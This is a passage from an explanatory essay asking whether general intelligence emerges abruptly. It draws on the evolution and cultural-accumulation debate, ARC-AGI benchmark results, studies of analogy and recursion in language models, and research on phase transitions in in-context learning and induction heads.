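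Brains still matter in the cultural account. Chimpanzees raised among people don't become engineers, so some difference between individual humans and chimpanzees must explain why only humans could sustain such a culture. Yudkowsky can say that this difference is the small change to the brain he argues for, and Hanson and Vinding can reply that the change did little by itself for a very long time. The cultural account therefore weakens the claim that a better brain quickly produces enormous power, but it leaves open how large a change to the brain was needed for culture to develop.

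### What in AI corresponds to evolution?

All these arguments depend on some part of AI development playing the role that evolution played for humans. Pretraining could play at least three different roles in this analogy, and each leads to a different forecast.

| Pretraining corresponds to | The human jump corresponds to | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | The point in training at which a model becomes a general learner | Abilities could jump while developers keep training or enlarging the same design |
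| A lifetime's learning | A change in the network's design or in the way it learns | More data brings steady gains, and jumps come from new designs |
| Cultural inheritance | The time when AI systems begin to add to the knowledge that later systems learn from | A rapid rise towards the level of the existing record, then slower progress until AI systems extend it |

In-context learning is the most natural support for comparing AI training to evolution. Training makes a vast number of small adjustments to a model and can produce the ability to learn from a prompt, much as natural selection made many small changes to genomes and produced animals that learn during their lives. If this comparison is right, people could produce a general learner without trying to. But pretraining also gives models knowledge of French and chemistry, which evolution doesn't give newborns.

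Pretraining resembles a lifetime's learning because it strengthens and weakens connections in response to experience, starting from a network that knows nothing. In this analogy, researchers play the role of evolution by choosing the design and the learning rule. But the amounts of experience differ enormously. Somebody who hears 15,000 words a day hears about 110 million by the age of 20. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words, which is roughly 2,000 times as much text. If pretraining corresponds to a lifetime's learning, it is very inefficient compared with a human's, and a design that learned from as little experience as a child does might count as the missing small change.

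The third match concerns what models learn from. Language models start with a record of human culture, whereas human ancestors had to create their culture while evolving the ability to use it, and neither could develop far without the other. A commenter on the essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that someone who took the computers and code for a modern language model back to 1950 might not have got it to do much, because there was no internet to train it on. On this view, fluent AI systems arrived suddenly partly because they could learn from knowledge that people had accumulated over thousands of years. Forecasts then depend on when AI systems can add to that knowledge, and how fast.

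A model could absorb culture through a process that resembles childhood in some ways and evolution in others. The forecast would then depend on how much weight each resemblance deserves, and we can't determine that from the human case.

The genome is the hardest part of the human story to match to anything in AI systems. It has about three billion letters of at most two bits each, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. A human brain has something like 100 trillion connections, far too many for the genome to specify one by one. Genes can provide a rough plan and ways of learning. An animal's discoveries do not enter its genes, so they are lost when it dies unless another animal copies them. Culture gave human ancestors a second way to pass information between generations, so knowledge could build up without genetic change.

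Machine learning has no comparable bottleneck. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which take up about 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than 450 times the capacity of the genome. A developer can copy all of them exactly and continue training from the copy. Yudkowsky himself remarks that training can store patterns much faster than evolution lays down genes, although he thinks the patterns are shallower. If the human jump came mainly from gaining a second channel for passing on information, AI may have no similar jump to make, because its main channel could always carry so much.

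AI systems may still partly match the human case. Developers often start a new model from random weights. The program that defines the model is then as compact as a genome, although the new model also inherits training data and sometimes the outputs of older models. A model also loses what it works out during a conversation unless somebody saves it in notes or uses it for training. If models could reliably keep and share such discoveries, they would gain something like the human second channel. The size of the gain depends on how much of value they currently lose, which may be far less than animals lost.

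### One case

We know of only one species that has built spaceships, and many things changed in its lineage. Brains grew, hands became more skilful, groups probably became larger, and language and teaching appeared. With one case, we can't hold the other changes constant to see which one mattered.

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* examines whether greater intelligence gives species other than humans power over their less intelligent neighbours. If it generally did, chimpanzees should dominate the leopards they live alongside, but leopards sometimes kill them. The essay finds no general pattern in which the most intelligent animal controls its surroundings, and suggests that humans differ from other animals in some qualitative way. This is evidence against a steady relation between intelligence and power, but it doesn't show how a species crosses the divide, since only humans have.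 The essay leaves open whether a similar divide separates people from future AI.

A selection effect makes the single case even less informative. Only a generally intelligent species could ask how its intelligence arose, so we would be looking back on a success however unlikely it was. The human case shows that evolution can produce general intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a small change to a brain would do so.

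Researchers have also looked for examples in other technologies. Yudkowsky cites the first nuclear reactor, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, all of which he sees as abrupt advances. Christiano prefers the Industrial Revolution, ships and chess engines, where progress was gradual. Alexander calls this "reference class tennis", because each side can always answer with another example. He notes that Yudkowsky had concluded by 2013 that the analogies contradict one another and that people should reason about how intelligence works instead.

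### From speed to a line

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how fast AI will improve. To draw a conclusion about where narrow systems end, we would also have to assume that whatever rose abruptly in human ancestors is the same thing that general AI systems have and narrow ones lack. We can't infer this from speed alone. Computers could become a thousand times faster in a year without changing in kind, and a reactor has an exact critical point at *k* = 1 even if engineers take ten years to reach it.

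Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of an abrupt rise in intelligence, writes that humans have a "core" that generalises very widely, which chimpanzees lack. In 2021 he did not think that pretraining had produced this core. He described both GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari and board games, as having "a weirdly shallow kind of generality", and ranked both below a chimpanzee in depth. Language models have become far more capable since then, so his verdict on GPT-3 may not apply to them. But the number of tasks they can do would not settle the matter for him, because he accepts that shallow patterns learned from enough data can cover a wide range.

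Christiano, by contrast, accepts that there may be a threshold of universality between narrow and general systems, above which a system could keep learning without limit, but he denies that crossing it would cause a sudden rise in what AI can do. He expects developers to cross it early, with weak systems, because they will accept a slower or more expensive system to get something so useful. In 2018 he suspected that researchers could already build a universal system, but that it would be too slow to be worth the trouble.

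Hanson's and Vinding's accounts are about how populations accumulate culture, so they don't by themselves draw a line between individual AI systems. A person who grew up alone would not accumulate much, yet we would not call that person's mind narrow in the way a chess engine is. To draw that line, the accounts would have to be about what lets one learner take part in a culture, such as the ability to learn an unfamiliar skill from someone else's explanation.

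## Which of the abilities that set humans apart do pretrained models have?

Language models can learn an unfamiliar skill from an explanation. A good model will play an invented card game passably after reading a one-paragraph description of it. It is harder to say whether models have the abilities that researchers have credited to humans alone, such as reasoning about relations, recursion and a culture that builds on itself. Recent models do well on many tests of these abilities, but critics often suspect that a model passed because its training data contained something very similar.

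### Analogies

In 2008 Keith Holyoak, writing with Penn and Povinelli, argued that only humans can systematically compare relations between things that look nothing alike. Fifteen years later, in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave GPT-3 and human volunteers the same analogy problems in text form. Some were grids of numbers with one entry missing, modelled on a standard intelligence test. Others were letter-string problems, such as what ijk changes to if abc changes to abd. Most people answer ijl, because in each string the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. The letters differ, so the solver has to match the changes. GPT-3 equalled or beat the volunteers on most types of problem, without any training on the tasks.

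Letter puzzles of this kind have been in print since the 1980s, so GPT-3 may have been trained on many of them. *Response* (2023) rejects the conclusion that language models have a general ability to reason about new problems, arguing that the methods used could not test for one.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave people and GPT models letter-string analogies that used shuffled alphabets. If the alphabet begins m, t, b, k, z and mtb changes to mtk, then tbk should change to tbz, because the last letter is replaced by the next one in the alphabet. People still did well, but the GPT models' scores fell, which suggests that the models relied partly on knowing the usual order of the letters.

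Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the altered problems also require counting places along an unfamiliar list. Language models often count badly, for reasons that have little to do with analogy. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code to do the counting solved the altered problems about as well as people did. The code helps roughly as running a finger along a printed list helps a person, but the result describes a model with a tool rather than a model alone. Psychologists have a similar disagreement about whether apes fail some tests because they lack the ability being tested or because of the tests' other demands.

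In 2025 Webb and different colleagues looked for the mechanism inside a language model. They gave it sequences of arbitrary words in the pattern ABA or ABB and traced which parts of the network affected its answers. Early parts replaced each word with something like a variable, such as "first item" or "second item". Middle parts used the variables to continue the pattern, and late parts looked up which word the predicted variable stood for. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more broadly that structured representations inside a model help it draw inferences from a prompt.

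This looks much like separating roles from their fillers, which Penn and colleagues thought conventional networks could not do without a fundamental change in design. They could reply that the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, is that change. They could also point out that ABA is a pattern of repetition, and that tamarin monkeys can tell such patterns apart.

Chollet's grid puzzles are a harder test. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives an average human solving time of about 30 seconds for the first set, ARC-AGI-1, and about 300 seconds for the second, ARC-AGI-2. It also reports that models that answer at once still did poorly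 on the first set in March 2026. Models that first write out a long chain of reasoning did much better. On the second set, the best competition score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

The foundation believes that some of this progress comes from training on puzzles similar to ARC's. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After enough rounds, a new puzzle will usually resemble one the model has trained on. The foundation's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3, in which the prompt showed grids only as numbers and did not mention ARC. The model's reasoning still called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours that ARC uses for those numbers. So Gemini 3 had learned the format well, although this doesn't show that it had trained on millions of similar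 puzzles.

### Recursion

Language models easily produce nested sentences and write computer programs made largely of nested brackets. In *Large linguistic models* (2023, updated in 2025 with newer models), Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes tested something harder, whether a model can analyse the structure of a sentence as a linguist would. They wrote 30 new sentences for each of three grammatical tasks, so that no model could have seen an analysis of them, and made up 30 small languages for a fourth task about sounds. Three graduate students in linguistics marked the answers, and the table shows the share of the 30 items that at least two of them marked correct.

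| Task | What the model had to do | o1 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion | Draw a tree diagram of a sentence with nested phrases | 0.87 | about 0.36 |
| Ambiguity | Draw a tree for each meaning of a sentence such as "Eliza wanted her cast out" | 0.63 | 0.33 or less |
| Movement | Show where a displaced word started, such as "when" in "When do you think she will arrive?" | 0.93 | 0.20 to 0.27 |
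| Sounds | Work out from 40 invented words where a sound rule applies | 0.63 | below 0.14 |

OpenAI's o1, which appeared in September 2024, was the only one of the four that reasoned at length before answering, and Beguš and colleagues speculate that this explains its lead. Some of the recursion sentences nested one clause in the middle of another, such as "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented." They asked the models to add another layer, and o1 produced:

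"The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed was unprecedented."

The sentence is grammatical. Nietzsche admired the philosopher, the philosopher wrote the prose, and the prose expressed the worldview. To write it, a writer has to pair each noun with its verb from the inside out, as the crows did with brackets. Most people lose track after two levels of nesting, and this sentence has three. Beguš and colleagues argue that such sentences are so rare in ordinary writing that models cannot have learned them from many examples.

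The other three models' low scores are weak evidence that they lacked recursion, because most native speakers couldn't draw a correct syntax tree either. The three models usually recognised that a sentence was recursive, and all four models scored between 0.53 and 1.0 on naming the type of recursion and adding a layer. But some of the three models' errors did involve nesting. The models drew each tree by writing code full of nested brackets, and the older ones often left brackets out, so Beguš and colleagues had to repair the code before the trees would display. Later models write long programs that would not run if brackets were out of place.

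These results matter for the idea that a mutation gave humans the operation Merge. Nobody built Merge into o1, yet it learned to group words into units and to put those units inside others. A learner can apparently acquire that skill from text, at least from an enormous amount of it. Beguš and colleagues point out that the models trained on far more examples than a child ever hears. The training data must also have included linguists' own tree diagrams. A child learns to nest sentences from much less, and a supporter of Merge can say that the mutation explains this.

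### Using culture and adding to it

A model can explain how to make bitter manioc safe to eat because generations of South American cooks worked out the recipe and somebody wrote it down. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues think that most of what models do is like this. They argue that people should see large models as a new way to use information that other humans have accumulated, not mainly as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies. Farrell and Cosma Shalizi restate the view in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) and call it a category error to treat models as self-motivated agents in the making.

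If a language model is a store of human knowledge, asking whether it has crossed the threshold to general intelligence is a bit like asking whether a library has. This view also explains why models know so much without having discovered any of it. But models now seem to have proved theorems, which no library has done.

According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol has solved problems that had been open for a long time, including the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that every network of points and lines without a bridge, a line whose removal would cut off one part of the network from another, has a collection of loops that together pass along every line exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the loops around the six faces do this. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the conjecture since the 1970s, so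 the model could not have copied a proof from a textbook.

Faisal also mentions OpenAI's reported proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The Riemann proof would be one of the most important results in mathematics, so it needs careful checking. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi calls it a claimed proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The remaining risk with a Lean proof is that the formal statement may differ from the problem mathematicians care about.

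Farrell and Shalizi compare models to markets as well as to libraries. A market can produce a price that none of the traders knew, although few people would call it a mind. So a new result does not by itself refute their view, but their central claim, that models help people use what others have accumulated, now describes only part of what models do. The proofs also depend on people, who chose and stated the problems. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize organisers see 2026 as the year when AI showed it could work through open problems once somebody had formalised them. They are designing their next benchmark around the "invention gap", their term for tasks that need new ideas.

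Cumulative culture requires later learners to receive a new result and build on it, and there is little evidence that models do this for one another. A model can build on its own work within a single task. In one maze game, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to find its way, then a second to handle fights with guards, then a third to predict moving patrols, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. But this is closer to one person getting better at a game than to a tradition passed between learners.

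The loop that produces practice puzzles comes closer, because one model's successful reasoning becomes the next model's training data. In Henrich's model, skills decline when learners copy imperfectly and too few of them improve on what they copied. The loop largely avoids this decline by discarding any solution that fails the check. But the check has to be quick and reliable, as it can be for puzzles, programs and formal proofs. Much of what human cultures pass on, such as how to bring up a child or run a town, has no such check.

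So far, people have carried many of the important ideas from one generation of AI systems to the next. The ARC-AGI-3 paper traces one of these ideas, having models write out their reasoning. Researchers at Google first got better answers from existing models by prompting them to do this. OpenAI then developed the idea internally and sold it as o1. Models ran the experiments, but human researchers accumulated the knowledge.

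The pigeon experiments could be adapted to test for accumulation among models. Researchers could give a hard task to a chain of model instances, each starting with only the previous one's notes, and compare the last instance with a single one that had spent as much effort as the whole chain. If the chain did better, and kept improving as it grew longer, the notes would be acting as a culture. If it levelled off early, the instances would be passing on little more than any one of them could work out alone.

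### Games without instructions

Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to measure generality of learning. It has 135 small games, 25 of them public and the rest secret. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The games don't explain their rules or goals. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out numbers, letters and familiar symbols so that knowledge of any particular culture would help little.

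They scored each level by comparing the number of actions the AI system took, *a*, with a typical number for the people who completed the level, *h*:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

If people need 10 actions and the system takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. The amount of thinking doesn't affect the score, but blind trial and error lowers it a lot. Scores are capped so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the total. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

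The foundation's statement that humans solve 100% of the games means that some ordinary people can finish each game, not that an average person would solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level at the first attempt. It tested 414 candidates to arrive at the final set. The 100% figure is therefore partly a result of the designers reworking or dropping the other games.

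When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A system that finished only the first of five levels in every game would score about 6.7% if it matched human efficiency, and about 0.3% if it took five times as many actions. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on a different one. The table adds Faisal's December figures for newer models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

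| Model | Standard set-up | Developer's own context management |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes that it chooses to write down, and its private reasoning disappears after each move. The other one keeps that reasoning from move to move and compresses the history when it grows too long. ARC Prize tested Astra on both, with different amounts of reasoning:

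| Reasoning setting | Standard set-up | Developer's own context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Keeping the history raised scores far more than additional reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning on OpenAI's set-up beat Astra with maximum reasoning on the standard one by 34 points. OpenAI had already found in July that retaining reasoning and compressing the history tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

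Astra's weights were the same in both set-ups, so a difference in the trained network's abilities cannot explain the gap. The gap shows how much the score depends on memory. This fits Cantlon and Piantadosi's argument that an animal with too little capacity can seem to lack an ability altogether. In the standard set-up, some models that seemed unable to learn the games at all may have been forgetting what they had worked out.

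Each score suits a different comparison. The people who tested the games could remember earlier moves, so the developer's set-up is the fairer comparison with humans. The standard set-up is fairer for comparing companies because it gives every model the same interface. Comparisons that mix the two are misleading, and TNW admits it published one, which set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8% on the standard set-up. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, and now reports both scores.

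The standard score also gives some indication of how well models can pass on knowledge, because at every move the model has only its own written notes from earlier moves. Astra's notes were unusually compact, and it invented its own shorthand to track objects, positions and unfinished plans. Even so, at maximum reasoning it scored 36 points less with notes than with its full history. The loss might be greater in a chain of different models, where each relies on notes written by another.

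Astra learned the games with little experience. On OpenAI's set-up, it used fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model figured out how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected efficiency to still separate humans from AI even after AI could finish the games.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a pretrained model has generality of learning, but the score is based on actions and ignores both the money spent and the model's earlier training. The best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while human testers cost about $13 a game before bonuses. The ARC-AGI-3 paper warned that developers could train on thousands of similar games, which would make the secret ones less new to their models. ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't discuss whether OpenAI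 did so. The human testers had experience too, since many had presumably grown up with video games.

High scores on the benchmark can be misleading when a system was designed for it. Before the release, researchers at Duke University built software to help models with three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another public game, but on a further one it scored 0% with or without the software. The first winner of a preview contest, in 2025, was a small image network that learned which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, far more than the language models scored at launch, though the games were different. The network was closer to a narrow optimizer than to a general learner, so efficient search could be enough to earn low scores on the benchmark.

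ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it had said in advance that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same position always has the same result. Starting a business or bringing up a child has none of these features.

### Do current models already have general intelligence?

Early in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego, argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. In Erika Johnson's account of the article, Chen says that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

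Their argument has two parts. The first is that general intelligence requires breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within them. They say it does not require a human-like brain, nor does it require perfection, mastery of every task or abilities beyond any human's, since no human meets those requirements.

The second part looks at evidence in three tiers:

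- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and ordinary conversation. In a study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did real people.
- **Expert level:** gold medals in academic olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and his co-authors argue that leading models meet the first two tiers. Very few people meet the third, so failing it cannot disqualify a model any more than it disqualifies a person.

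The argument depends on comparing models with individual humans. Whole populations took many generations to produce cities and algebra, so a model that does as well as an individual could still lack whatever lets humans accumulate culture. Chen and his co-authors can reply that people call individuals intelligent without first checking what their societies achieved.

They also say that we judge people's intelligence by the tiers, but Chollet's objection to inferring intelligence from skill applies here. On his view, a mathematics medal is good evidence of general intelligence in a teenager but poor evidence of it in a model. According to the ARC-AGI-3 paper, current models' reasoning is tied to fields in which they have enough knowledge and can get exact feedback on their answers, while human reasoning is not tied to knowledge of a field. That contrast seems too sharp, because people also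 reason better about familiar things, though models may depend on familiarity much more.

Within weeks of the *Nature* article, results on ARC-AGI-3 seemed to support this objection. Models that could pass expert examinations scored less than 1% on games that ordinary people learned in minutes. Later scores have weakened the objection considerably, but they come from newer models, and the highest ones also come from set-ups with better memory. They support Chen's claim more strongly for models at the end of 2026 than for those at the beginning of the year, which he was writing about.

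Chen and his co-authors answer other objections too. One is that models confidently state false things, but humans also have false memories and biases, and we don't conclude that they lack intelligence. Critics who call models "stochastic parrots" say that they only recombine patterns from their training text and so must fail on new problems. The mathematical results are the best reply to this, if they hold up. Bergen concedes that "we do not understand why we were successful", so nobody can yet rule out unexpected failures.

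Goldfeder and colleagues cite the *Nature* article as an example of how confused the term AGI has become, and argue that general intelligence takes more than command of language. They cite a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which is whether a machine can make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Chen and his co-authors answer this kind of objection with the example of Stephen Hawking, whose intelligence did not depend on being able to move. But Hawking had moved around the world for two decades before he lost that ability, and afterward he could still have told someone else how to find the coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

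Goldfeder and colleagues judge a system by how fast it adapts to new tasks. Astra adapted quickly to each ARC game, but what it learned lasted only until the game ended. Its weights did not change, so unless somebody saves its notes or trains on its play, it will have to work out the same game again next time. A person who learned the game would still know it the next day and could teach it to a friend.

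## Does generality appear gradually or suddenly as models are trained?

GPT-6 Astra's quick adaptation to the ARC games is an example of in-context learning. Transformers develop this ability during training without developers programming it in, although training rewards only accurate prediction of the next item in a sequence. If the ability arrived suddenly, the point where it appeared would be a natural candidate for a threshold of generality. Such a point is hard to look for in a large language model because nobody can list the tasks in its training text. Researchers therefore train small transformers on a known number of artificial tasks.

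### Memorising tasks or learning new ones

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used one simple type of task. Each task was a hidden rule that multiplied each of eight numbers by a fixed weight and added up the results. In each prompt, the model saw up to 16 examples of inputs and outputs, with a little random noise in the outputs, and had to predict each output from the examples before it. The researchers drew a fixed set of rules at random, generated all the training data from them, and then tested the model on rules outside the set.

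A model could memorise the training rules and use the prompt to identify which one applied, or it could estimate the rule from the prompt alone with ridge regression, a standard statistical method. As a simple example, suppose each rule multiplies a single number, and the training rules were "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 4". If a prompt gives 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 from a new rule, the right answer for 3 is 6.

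- **Memorising:** "Multiply by 1" misses the two examples by 1 and 2, so its squared errors add up to 5. "Multiply by 4" misses by 2 and 4, which gives 20. With the amount of noise in the experiment (a variance of 0.25), "multiply by 1" comes out about ten trillion times more likely, so the model answers 3.
- **Generalising:** The model multiplies each input by its output and adds the results (2 + 8 = 10). It divides this by the sum of the squared inputs plus the noise variance (5 + 0.25) and gets a multiplier of 1.90, so it answers 5.7.

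If the prompt came from "multiply by 4" instead, memorising would give exactly 12 and generalising about 11.4. Memorising therefore does better on the training tasks, which are all that training rewards, and much worse on new tasks.

With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer matched the memorising strategy on old rules and did poorly on new ones. As the number of rules grew, its performance moved smoothly towards that of ridge regression, and with 32,768 rules it was close to the best possible on new rules. Pure memorising would still have done much worse on new rules with that many training rules, so a larger stock of memorised answers does not alone explain the model's performance.

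Raventós and colleagues found a sharper change when they kept the set of rules fixed and trained on more examples of each. The extra examples made the model memorise more when the set had 16,384 rules or fewer, but made it better at new rules when the set had 32,768 or more. The researchers place the threshold between these two sizes, and expect the smooth change in performance to become sudden as the number of examples per rule grows without limit.

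The threshold depends on the model and the task. A smaller transformer switched from memorising to generalising between 2,048 and 4,096 training rules, and making it deeper raised the number it needed, presumably because greater capacity leaves more room for memorising. This experiment is some evidence against the idea that networks become general simply by growing.

### Why models switch strategy

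Memorising scores better in training, so it is odd that a model ever generalises. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. The memorising strategy has to store every task, so it becomes more complicated as the number of tasks grows, while the generalising strategy stays the same. Their formula for the balance is:

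log-odds of memorising = γ × *N*^(1−α) × Δ*L* − Δ*K*

*N* is the amount of training, Δ*L* is how much more accurate memorising is on the training tasks, and Δ*K* is how much more complicated it is. They estimated complexity by running file-compression programs on the code and data that each strategy needs. Log-odds of 0 mean the two strategies have equal weight, log-odds of 3 give memorising 95% of the weight, and log-odds of −3 give it 5%.

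Early in training *N* is small, so the complexity term outweighs the accuracy term and the model generalises. The accuracy term grows with training, and the model can eventually switch to memorising. More tasks make Δ*K* larger, so the switch takes longer. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted this balance very closely in three kinds of artificial task by fitting only three constants.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculated when the change should happen without fitting any constants. They trained transformers on artificial documents, each with one of *D* topics, where a topic is a list of how often each word in a small vocabulary occurs. A model can learn these lists, or it can estimate the frequencies by counting the words in the document so far:

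chance that a word comes next = (times it has appeared + 1) / (words so far + size of vocabulary)

If a word has appeared 9 times in 96 words and the vocabulary has 32 words, its chance of appearing next is (9 + 1)/(96 + 32), or about 8%. This formula works for any topic, and the amount of data a model needs to learn it does not depend on the number of topics. To learn each topic's word frequencies, though, the model needs many more training words than there are frequencies. With a 64-word vocabulary, 32 topics have 2,048 frequencies, the number of words in 16 documents of 128 words. With 8,192 topics there are 524,288 frequencies, the number of words in 4,096 such documents. A model trained on many topics therefore uses the general formula for a long time before it specialises in those topics.

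The number of tasks may matter less than these experiments suggest. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that the generalising strategy is an unfinished version of the memorising one. They studied kernel machines, simpler learners whose internal features stay fixed, on the regression problem. These machines first learned the average of the training rules, then a simple formula that works for almost any rule, and only later the finer details that identify particular training rules, so a model that stops before the last stage looks like a general learner.

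On this account, generalisation depends on how closely the training rules resemble random draws from a bell curve. A large random sample of rules usually does, which would explain why the number of rules seemed decisive. Turnbull and Simon tested this with carefully chosen rules. In one experiment, a simple network generalised almost perfectly from only four rules and had not memorised them after a billion examples. In another, they trained transformers on 256 rules, adjusted so that extreme weights were as common as on a bell curve. These transformers kept generalising throughout training, whereas those trained on 256 ordinary random rules began to memorise. The theory covers only linear regression, so it may not apply to language.

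The training tasks also have to cover enough of the possible range. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), each rule was a direction in space, like a point on a globe. The training rules all lay within some angle of one pole, and the test rules lay near the opposite pole. Transformers could solve the test rules only once the training region reached about 120° from its pole, well past the equator, and that angle hardly changed with the number of dimensions.

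### How sharp is the switch?

The disagreement is mainly about what happens when training continues for a very long time. Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller model for four times as long and found the same threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute their conclusion because, in their own experiments, models drifted slowly towards memorising even with many tasks. If they are right, the apparent threshold depends partly on how long the models were trained, since a model on the general side would eventually memorise. Their formula also predicts that the change is fast but continuous near the boundary.

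Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for both positions. They used Markov chains, random sequences in which the chance of each next symbol depends only on the current one. A model can memorise the transition probabilities of every training chain, or it can look back through the sequence and count what has usually followed the current symbol. What the model ended up doing depended on the number of chains:

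| Training chains | What the transformer does |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorises the chains and never solves new ones well |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Learns to solve new chains, then turns to memorising if training continues |
| More than about 7,000 | Learns to solve new chains and keeps doing so |

They attribute the lower threshold to a race between two circuits, which are groups of weights that work together. Whichever circuit starts to predict well first gets most of the further training, and the other stops improving. When they slowed the growth of the generalising circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. It rose tenfold when they told the network which chain each sequence came from, which speeds up memorising.

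The upper threshold seems to come from the network's limited capacity to store chains. This threshold is less certain because nobody can train a network forever. Gibson and colleagues estimated it from the delay between learning to generalise and starting to memorise, which grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − *K*)², where *K* is the number of chains. By this formula, the delay is 25 times as long with 6,300 chains as with 3,500.

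The change at the lower threshold was very sharp. Of 64 copies of the same network trained with 94 chains and different random starting weights, some quickly developed the generalising circuit and the rest did not develop it in 50,000 training steps.

This circuit is called an induction head. If a sequence has contained A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head predicts B. It needs two steps:

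1. In the first layer, each position records which symbol came just before it.
2. In the second layer, the model looks for positions whose record matches the current symbol, and reads off the symbols there.

Gibson and colleagues simplified the transformer until two numbers controlled nearly all of this, one for each step. Both numbers began at zero and grew steadily, but the model's error barely changed for a long time and then dropped suddenly. This happened because of the softmax function, which turns scores into shares of the model's attention by raising a constant to the power of each score. Suppose one position in a sequence of 256 is the right one to look at, and all the others score 0. The right position gets about 3% of the attention if it scores 2, 18% if it scores 4, 61% if it scores 6 and 92% if it scores 8. A steady rise in the score therefore changes the model's behavior rapidly.

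*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small design choice can determine whether an ability appears suddenly. It analyses how a single-layer network learns to copy, which is part of what an induction head does. With softmax, the network's behaviour jumped as the training data increased, a first-order transition like ice melting. With linear attention, which leaves out the exponential step, the network began to change at a definite point but then developed smoothly.

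### Induction heads in language models

Artificial sequences may be a poor guide to language, but induction heads form abruptly in language models too. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on a billion tokens of English web text and also examined existing models with up to 7 billion weights. They could predict when induction heads would form from two training settings:

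number of updates = 574,000 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

*B* is the number of text passages in each update and *C* is the length of each passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens, which is less than 5% of the way through the training runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed points, so a sudden change can also be easy to predict.

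Model size made no significant difference to when induction heads formed, and even a model with 50 million weights developed them. The heads therefore can't explain why large language models are so much better than small ones at learning from a prompt. Researchers also disagree about how much in-context learning depends on them, because some evidence suggests that models rely mainly on other attention heads to learn a task from examples.

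### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

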